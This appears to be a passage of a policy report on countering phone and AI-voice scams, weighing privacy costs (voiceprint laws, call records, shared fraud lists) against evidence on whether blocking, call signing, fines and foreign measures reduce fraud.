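Illinois restricts the collection of voiceprints under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company must first tell the person in writing what it is collecting and why, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and destroy it within three years of the person's last contact with the company, or sooner if the purpose has ended. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A 2024 amendment limits each person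 to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. A service that negligently made voiceprints of 50,000 Illinois residents without a release could still owe $50 million.

The Illinois law has no general exception for preventing fraud, but it exempts financial institutions covered by federal privacy law, so a bank could keep the voiceprints of known fraudsters more easily than a cloning service could. Texas also requires notice and consent, but only its attorney general can sue. In Europe, the GDPR treats biometric data used to identify someone as a special category, and a company's interest in stopping fraud is not enough to permit processing the data. The company would normally need the person's explicit consent or a specific law that allows the processing.

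Comparing a live reading with the uploaded sample intrudes much less on privacy than keeping a blocked-voice list. The speaker is present and can sign a release, and the service can delete both voiceprints once it has the result. To maintain a blocked-voice list, the service must store voiceprints for as long as the protection lasts. Public figures could give permission in return for the protection, but a banned scammer would have no reason to.

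Checking uploads against a list of banned users' voices would also cause many errors. At the earlier illustrative rate of one false match in 10,000 comparisons, a list of 1,000 voices would wrongly stop nearly 10% of honest uploads. The voice on file might also belong to someone other than the scammer. If the scammer had cloned a grandchild's voice, the service could ban the grandchild from using their own voice.

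### Call records and shared lists

Call records can reveal a great deal about people even without the content of their calls. For example, a call to a cancer clinic followed by calls to an insurer and a hospice suggests a diagnosis. EFF and ACLU also cite calls to suicide and sexual-assault hotlines and to addiction-recovery sponsors. According to CDT and EPIC, in a second breach that AT&T disclosed in 2024, thieves took the call and text records of nearly all its wireless customers, about 110 million people, from a cloud system that had no second login check. Anyone who also had a reliable list of each number's owner could use such records to identify who had called whom.

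Call records can also expose people to abusers in their own homes. Free Press (2024), a media-policy group, quoted a warning to the FCC that an abuser with access to a survivor's call history limits the survivor's ability to seek help. In 2023 the FCC required carriers to leave calls and texts to domestic violence hotlines off the bills customers see. CDT and EPIC argue that the KYC proposal moves in the opposite direction by having carriers hold more information about the same people.

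Carriers need call records to connect and bill calls, so scoring those records for fraud requires little new data collection. Sending them to other companies exposes much more, but a carrier can limit the exposure by sharing only the suspicious caller's number and how many calls it made, because other companies don't need to know who answered.

Instead of ID checks for prepaid phones, the National Consumer Law Center proposes requiring carriers to look for accounts that make far more calls than a person or family would. Most users would not have to show documents, but a volunteer calling 200 voters from a prepaid phone would look much like a scammer.

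A mistake on a shared list can lead several companies to reject the same person. Suppose a scammer pays for a voice-agent account with a freelancer's stolen card, and the platform reports the card and the freelancer's name to an exchange. Months later, three phone companies reject the freelancer's applications. None of them made the report, and they may not want to explain their fraud rules. A business whose agent is flagged can appeal to the platform that flagged it, but the freelancer doesn't know which company to ask.

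In Europe, the GDPR generally lets the freelancer ask what a company holds about them and have errors corrected, and the company must normally pass the correction to everyone who received the data. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute what a consumer reporting agency says about them, and the agency must usually investigate within 30 days. It is unclear whether a service for exchanging scam signals would count as such an agency.

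### Designs that collect less

| Design | What it protects | What it gives up in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis on the user's phone | The conversation never leaves the phone | Comparison with other calls in the campaign; protection for anyone else |
| Short retention of transcripts and records | A thief or a subpoena finds less | Evidence when a victim reports late or a traceback is slow |
| Checking ID without keeping a copy | The phone company has no document to lose | A direct link from the account to a person, and easy recognition of a scammer who returns |
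| ID only for high-volume customers | Ordinary callers can stay anonymous | Campaigns that a scammer splits among many small accounts |
| Independent appeal | People whom a company has wrongly blocked or listed | Some speed, and some secrecy about the rules |

A phone that analyzes calls itself could, after an alert, ask the user for permission to report the caller's number and the time, but not the conversation. Carriers could then count reports against each number, which would recover some of the information they lose when analysis stays on the phone. A scammer with 5,000 numbers would still draw few reports on each. Google's fake call detection reveals even less, because it never examines the conversation, but it covers only calls that show a contact's number.

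Companies can keep some records longer than others. A platform could erase ordinary transcripts after 30 days and keep those from flagged accounts until the investigation ends. If a victim complained after three months about an account that nobody had flagged, the transcript would be gone. The platform could still have the account name, phone numbers and call times if it kept those longer, and they are enough for a traceback. INCOMPAS accepts a four-year retention period for identity records, provided the FCC sets security requirements that small companies can afford.

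Checking ID without keeping it could work like this:

1. The customer shows the document to a verification company.
2. That company tells the phone company that the document is genuine and belongs to the customer, and supplies a code.
3. The phone company stores the code and keeps no copy of the document.
4. If investigators trace scam calls to the account, they take the code and a court order to the verification company.

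Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, makes a similar case about bank rules. It wants regulators to allow portable digital credentials and proofs of single facts about a customer, so that banks don't have to stockpile personal data. In the phone version, the verification company would still have to keep the identity records, because step 4 depends on them. Thousands of small phone companies would have less personal data to protect, but the verification company would become a much more valuable target for data theft.

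If every phone company received the same code for a person, a provider that closed a scammer's account could warn the other four providers in the invented campaign, but data brokers could use the code to follow honest customers between companies. Using a different code for each company would prevent this tracking but also hide the scammer's other accounts. The verification company could solve most of the problem by linking a person's codes only after a provider had confirmed fraud, though someone would have to decide what counted as confirmation.

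An independent appeal needs a reviewer who can see the evidence but doesn't share all of it with the applicant, because a scammer could use a full explanation to avoid being flagged again. The reviewer could still tell the freelancer that a particular payment card caused the problem and ask for proof of the theft. Accounts should generally stay suspended during a review so that scammers can't resume calling by filing an appeal, but honest businesses would then depend on a quick decision.

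If the FCC limits ID checks to high-volume customers, carriers will also have to monitor small accounts. The US Secret Service seized 100,000 SIM cards from one network in 2025, and the National Consumer Law Center infers that its operators bought them in bulk. The center wants the FCC to require ID from anyone buying more than a set number of cards. If the limit were five cards, and each card could place 100 calls a day before a carrier blocked it, the hypothetical scammer would have to make 100 separate anonymous purchases for each day of calling. Paying other people to buy the cards would get around the limit but bring back some of the labour that the software had removed.

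## Whether the measures reduce fraud

The loss of privacy would be easier to accept if the measures clearly protected people. Showing that they do requires separate evidence that a measure catches what it targets, that people then get fewer scam calls, and that they lose less money. Companies mostly publish figures on what they catch.

Nomorobo (2026), which sells call blocking, reports that it stopped over 86 million unwanted robocalls to its customers in 2025, more than 98% of those that reached their lines. The true share is probably lower because Nomorobo can't count unwanted calls it didn't recognise. The 86 million calls were also only about 0.3% of the unwanted robocalls Americans received that year. A blocked call costs the scammer half a cent, and the scammer can then call someone else.

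### How scammers make up for blocked calls

Suppose carriers start blocking half of the hypothetical bank campaign's 50,000 daily calls, which cuts its conversations from 2,000 to 1,000 a day. The scammer can get back to 2,000 by dialling 100,000 people a day, which raises the daily bill from $650 to about $900. The carriers could then truthfully report that they block 50,000 scam calls a day, even though the scammer talks to as many people as before.

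The scammer could also accept a drop from 2,000 conversations a day to 1,000 and choose the targets better. If one conversation in 100 led to a loss of $1,000, the original campaign took $20,000 a day. With a stolen list of the bank's real customers, the agent could greet people by name and mention their branch. If three in 100 then paid, the smaller campaign would take $30,000 a day, so losses would rise by half even though the number of scam calls fell by half.

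Alex Quilici, chief executive of the call-blocking company YouMail, told AARP, the American organisation for older people, that enforcement had removed some of the biggest callers and that part of the fall in calls came from scammers "getting highly targeted".

Other scam callers keep calling in bulk but spread the calls over more numbers. Enterprise Security Tech describes a loan campaign that made about 70 million robocalls in one month from more than 50,000 numbers. That is about 50 calls a day from each number, half the volume that Caller ID Reputation considers safe for an honest business.

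Scammers can also switch from calls to texts. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), automated texts were the most common way for imposter scammers to reach people in 2025. Call blocking may have pushed some scammers towards texting, but texts are also cheap and suit scams that need a victim to click a link, so the shift could have happened anyway.

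### Robocalls since 2018

Large US phone companies had to start signing calls by the end of June 2021. The usual estimate of robocall volume comes from YouMail, which extrapolates from calls to its millions of users (*U.S. Consumers Received Over 4.3 Billion Robocalls in July 2025*). People who install a blocking app may get more unwanted calls than others, but that would distort the estimated total more than the trend.

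| Year | Robocalls, YouMail's estimate | Losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 58.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 2021 | 50.5 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 2023 | 50 to 55 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2025 | 52.5 billion | $20.9 billion |

Whether robocalls rose or fell depends on the starting year. The 2025 total is 10% below that of 2019 but 14% above the 45.9 billion of 2020, when the pandemic had probably closed many call centres. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* puts the total between about 50 and 55 billion in each of the past five years.

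Many automated calls are appointment and payment reminders. YouMail (2026) counted nearly 30 billion telemarketing and scam calls in 2025. *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) greatly overstates the number of scams by using what is almost certainly the same figure for scam calls and texts alone.

YouMail used to count scam robocalls separately, and its *U.S. Consumers Received Over 4.4 Billion Robocalls in June 2025* (2025) put them at 0.63 billion that month, or 14% of all robocalls. The National Consumer Law Center (2022) cites YouMail's estimate that 44% of robocalls in 2019 were scams, which works out at more than two billion a month. If both estimates are right, scam robocalls fell by about 70% in six years.

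This is the most encouraging trend in the American data, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. June 2025 is a single month, and YouMail may have changed how it labels calls. A caller who pushes a worthless Medicare plan could be counted as a telemarketer or a scammer, and a voice agent that hangs up on voicemail might not be counted at all. In July 2025, YouMail merged scams and telemarketing into one row of its table, so outsiders can't extend the comparison past June.

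Scam and telemarketing calls together averaged 2.14 billion a month in 2024 and 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025, according to the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2025), which used YouMail's data. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports that the total had fallen to 2.13 billion in July 2026.

PIRG blamed the 2025 rise on phone companies that had not installed the required anti-robocall technology. That explanation doesn't fit the following year well, because unwanted calls fell by about a sixth with no obvious improvement in compliance. CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month* reported that fewer than half of the companies had fully installed the technology in September 2025, and an October 2026 PIRG release carried by Targeted News Service put full compliance at 42%.

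YouMail's releases also contain errors. In the December 2025 release, the monthly total is down 5.7% from December 2024, but the daily average is up 15.6%. These changes can't both be correct, because the two months have the same number of days.

### Complaints to the FTC

In the 2025 fiscal year, the FTC received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls through the National Do Not Call Registry, a list of numbers that telemarketers may not call. Most were about robocalls. The total was about half the 2021 level, according to Orrick's *FTC releases its 2025 National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025).

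Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026) notes that robocall complaints peaked in fiscal 2017. Signing became mandatory almost four years later, so it can't explain why complaints began to fall. Some of the decline may come from people who don't answer unknown calls and so have nothing to report, or who have given up complaining. Complaints rose again in 2025, by about 26% nationally, according to KSL's *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines*.

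### Reported losses

Losses have risen steadily. In *The AI Deception Machine*, Senate testimony for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2026) gives the FBI totals in the table above and adds that losses to imposter scams reported to the FTC reached $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure.

The FBI total is a poor measure of phone fraud, however, because the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of every kind of online crime. Investment fraud ($8.6 billion) and business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier ($3 billion), made up more than half of the 2025 total. Government impersonation and fake technical support, which often involve a call, together came to about $2.9 billion. The FBI total would still have risen even if phone companies had halved the losses from scam calls.

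The FTC records how the scammer first made contact, which is more useful here. *Still getting robocalls?* (Keane, 2025) reported that losses to scams that began with a phone call jumped in 2025. *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (WJR, 2026) gives an average loss of $3,973 per scam-call victim in the first half of 2026. That average and the FTC's 2025 median of $1,835 don't show that losses doubled, because a few very large losses raise an average much more than a median.

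Reported losses also depend on how many victims come forward. In AP-NORC's February 2026 poll, *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, only 15% of those asked about reporting a scam had told federal law enforcement. If that share rose to 20%, reported losses would rise by a third even if fraud stayed the same. Winters estimates that true losses are seven to 25 times the reported $21 billion, or about $150 billion to more than $500 billion. Only a very large yearly change would be detectable within a range that wide.

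### The $893 million tied to AI

The FBI counted AI-assisted fraud for the first time in its report on 2025. It linked AI to 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of total reported losses. The count includes only cases in which the victim noticed the AI and said so, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*. Someone who gave a security code to a fake bank agent would probably report a bank impersonator without mentioning AI. The FBI acknowledges that the figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

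Victims could also mistake a human caller with a flat voice for AI. But the larger problem for judging phone fraud is that the $893 million covers many kinds of fraud. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, and many of those use fake videos of celebrities. The remaining $261 million includes every other kind of fraud involving AI, and the share from voice calls is unknown.

*Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (Ferraro, 2026), given to the same Senate committee, says the FTC doesn't count investment scams that use deepfakes separately. It also cites a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. At the forecast's growth rate of 32% a year, losses would have been about $21 billion in 2025. The FBI recorded almost exactly that amount for all internet crime, so the forecast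 seems to describe fraud in general, with or without AI.

Winters argues that losses "absolutely exploded" once generative AI was on the market, which the testimony dates to the end of 2023. The FBI's figures don't show growth speeding up after that. Losses grew by 97% between 2019 and 2021, by 81% between 2021 and 2023, and by 67% between 2023 and 2025. AI may still have made some scams more profitable, and growth might have slowed further without it. But losses were already growing quickly before scammers had these tools, so the rise alone can't show what AI contributed.

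### The search for cause and effect

A trend can't show what a measure achieved without an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Nobody appears to have published a study with a comparison group that measures scam calls or losses before and after a provider removal or a blocking order. Among academic researchers, Prasad and colleagues come closest with their honeypots, but they could not attribute the fall in calls to any single cause.

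YouMail estimated 4.3 billion robocalls in July 2025, the month before the FCC's mass removal of providers. The monthly total fell to a multi-year low of about 3.8 billion in October but was back up to 4.35 billion by July 2026. The comparison is rough, but it looks like the pattern the Congressional Research Service describes, in which volume drops after a countermeasure and rebounds as callers find new numbers.

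Unwanted calls, however, fell from 2.6 billion in July 2025 to 2.13 billion a year later, so reminders and other ordinary robocalls accounted for the whole rebound. A lasting effect of the removals could explain the drop, but so could a change in YouMail's labelling or a move by scammers to live or targeted calls. Robocalls had also begun falling before August, dropping 7.6% between May and June. And because few of the removed companies seem to have been signing calls, the removals alone probably didn't stop nearly half a billion calls a month.

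Fines are even harder to evaluate, because callers have paid few of them. Between January 2018 and November 2023, the FCC referred nine robocall cases to the Justice Department, which actively pursued collection in two, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2023 the government collected none of the penalties it imposed that year.

The staggered introduction of call signing is hard to use as a test of whether it reduces fraud. Large providers had to start in 2021, and many small ones had until 2022 or 2023, so researchers would typically compare the customers of companies that had adopted it with those of companies that hadn't yet. But a provider signs the calls its own customers make, and the benefit goes to the people they call, who may use any carrier. Each stage therefore gave a little protection to every carrier's subscribers, leaving no clean comparison group.

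Blocking and warning labels are easier to study because they protect the carrier's own customers. A carrier could turn on a new warning for a randomly chosen group and later compare that group's losses with those of other customers. If one customer in 1,000 lost money to a phone scam each year and the warning prevented a fifth of those losses, the carrier would need about 350,000 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. The largest US carriers have far more customers than this. However, a carrier would have to learn from banks or a survey who lost money. Scammers who gave up on the protected group might also call the others more, which would make the warning look more effective than it was.

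The FCC may soon publish data that would help show whether these measures reduce fraud. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) proposes rating phone companies both on their conduct, such as whether they offer blocking tools, and on whether fewer illegal calls reach their customers. The agency would also count legitimate calls that a company blocked by mistake. Comments closed on 2 October 2026. If the scorecard gave each carrier's results over time and the dates on which it changed its blocking, researchers could check whether the trend shifted after those changes.

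The plan covers only companies with retail customers. A gateway provider that sells only to other phone companies would get no rating, however many scam calls it let into the country.

### Countries that chose differently

Britain has relied less on signatures and more on having carriers block calls from abroad that show a British number. The regulator Ofcom reported in 2022 that complaints about scam calls at the phone company TalkTalk had fallen by 65% after it began blocking such calls from abroad. In February 2024, Ofcom decided not to adopt a system like STIR/SHAKEN for the time being.

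A 65% fall in complaints at one company is the largest measured effect of any phone-network measure described here. However, the figure does not measure losses, and scammers could have turned to customers of companies that had not started blocking. The measure stops calls from abroad that display a domestic number, but it would not stop the invented campaign's calls from rented numbers.

France went further than the United States on authentication. Since October 2024, a 2020 law has required French phone companies to cut off calls that fail authentication. Mobile numbers are harder to police than landlines, because a call from abroad that shows a French mobile number may come from a real customer who is travelling. Even perfect authentication would not stop the many sales calls that come from genuine numbers, so continued unwanted calls do not necessarily mean the law has failed.

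Australian carriers have worked under an industry code on tracing and blocking scam calls since December 2020. Reported scam losses still climbed to A$3.1 billion in 2022, then fell to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. The timing of the fall fits other changes better than it fits the code. The government opened its National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023, and around the same time banks began delaying more suspicious payments and the authorities took down more fake investment sites. The Scams Prevention Framework can't have contributed, because its main duties have not begun.

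Since 2020, Singapore's carriers have put a plus sign in front of the number on calls from abroad so that foreign callers can't pass as local offices, and subscribers can now block all international calls. Yet reported scam losses rose from about S$650 million in 2023 to S$1.1 billion in 2024. A few very large cryptocurrency thefts explain part of the rise, and many other scams ran through social media and messaging apps, which phone companies don't control. The loss totals therefore don't show whether the call measures worked.

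The four countries define and collect losses differently, so ranking them would mean little. Counts of unwanted calls also differ between surveys. Techdirt's *America Is Drowning In Scam Calls And Texts*, an opinion piece, cites a survey by Talker Research in which Americans got twice as many scam calls and texts as people in any other country. Hiya found in its own survey that the French got more unwanted calls than Americans did.

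### What people say about deepfake calls

Hiya surveyed more than 12,000 people in six countries for its *State of the Call 2026*. According to a summary in MarTech Series, one in four Americans said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past 12 months, and another 24% weren't sure they could tell. Hiya sells phone companies protection against these calls, and the summary emphasizes that 38% of subscribers would consider switching to a carrier that protected them better.

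A larger problem is that people can't reliably recognise a synthetic voice. If respondents suspected real callers as often as the listeners tested by Barrington and colleagues did, one in four could report a deepfake call even if nobody had received one. Some people who did receive one would be fooled and answer no. The survey shows that many Americans suspect they have heard a fake voice, but it can't show how many have.

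Ferraro cites an earlier Hiya survey, from late 2024, which found that 26% of UK residents had received a deepfake call in a year and that 35% of those had lost money. These results are hard to believe because they imply that about 9% of residents, or roughly five million adults, lost money to a deepfake call in a single year. The official Crime Survey for England and Wales estimates about four million fraud incidents of every kind a year.

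Hiya's count of unwanted calls is also high. Americans in the 2026 survey reported 9.9 a week, while YouMail's estimate for July 2026 is equivalent to fewer than two unwanted robocalls a week for each adult. Hiya's question includes calls from live salespeople, which YouMail's figure excludes, and people who find the calls maddening probably overestimate how many they get. Repeating the survey each year could still show whether people feel more or less bothered by the calls, if Hiya keeps the wording and sample the same.

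### The figure no voice company publishes

By early December 2026, no speech-synthesis service or voice-agent platform appeared to have published the share of automated scam campaigns that it stops. ElevenLabs and Retell describe their safeguards but don't give this figure, and Senator Hassan's letters don't appear to have produced one. In its notice on the scorecard, the FCC suggests using data from phone companies, the Industry Traceback Group and the FTC, but doesn't mention voice companies.

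A count of closed accounts wouldn't show whether the measures reduce fraud. A platform that closed 1,000 scam accounts might have stopped nearly every campaign it carried, or one in ten, and it can't tell which from its own records because it doesn't know how many it missed. Campaigns that run on downloaded models don't appear in any platform's account records.

Outside complaints could help investigators estimate what share of scam campaigns a platform catches. Suppose they traced 200 complaints about scam calls by AI agents to one platform, each to a different account. If the platform had closed 120 of those accounts before anyone outside alerted it, it would be catching about 60% of the campaigns that reached victims and drew a complaint. Investigators could use its call logs to count the conversations each account held before it was closed. The estimate would somewhat understate the platform's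 performance, since a campaign it stopped before the first call would never produce a complaint.

The Industry Traceback Group could collect this information by adding a question to the requests it already sends. It traced more than 1,400 live scam calls in 2024, so a sample of 200 is realistic if enough of them turn out to be automated. But many voice-agent platforms may have no duty to answer.
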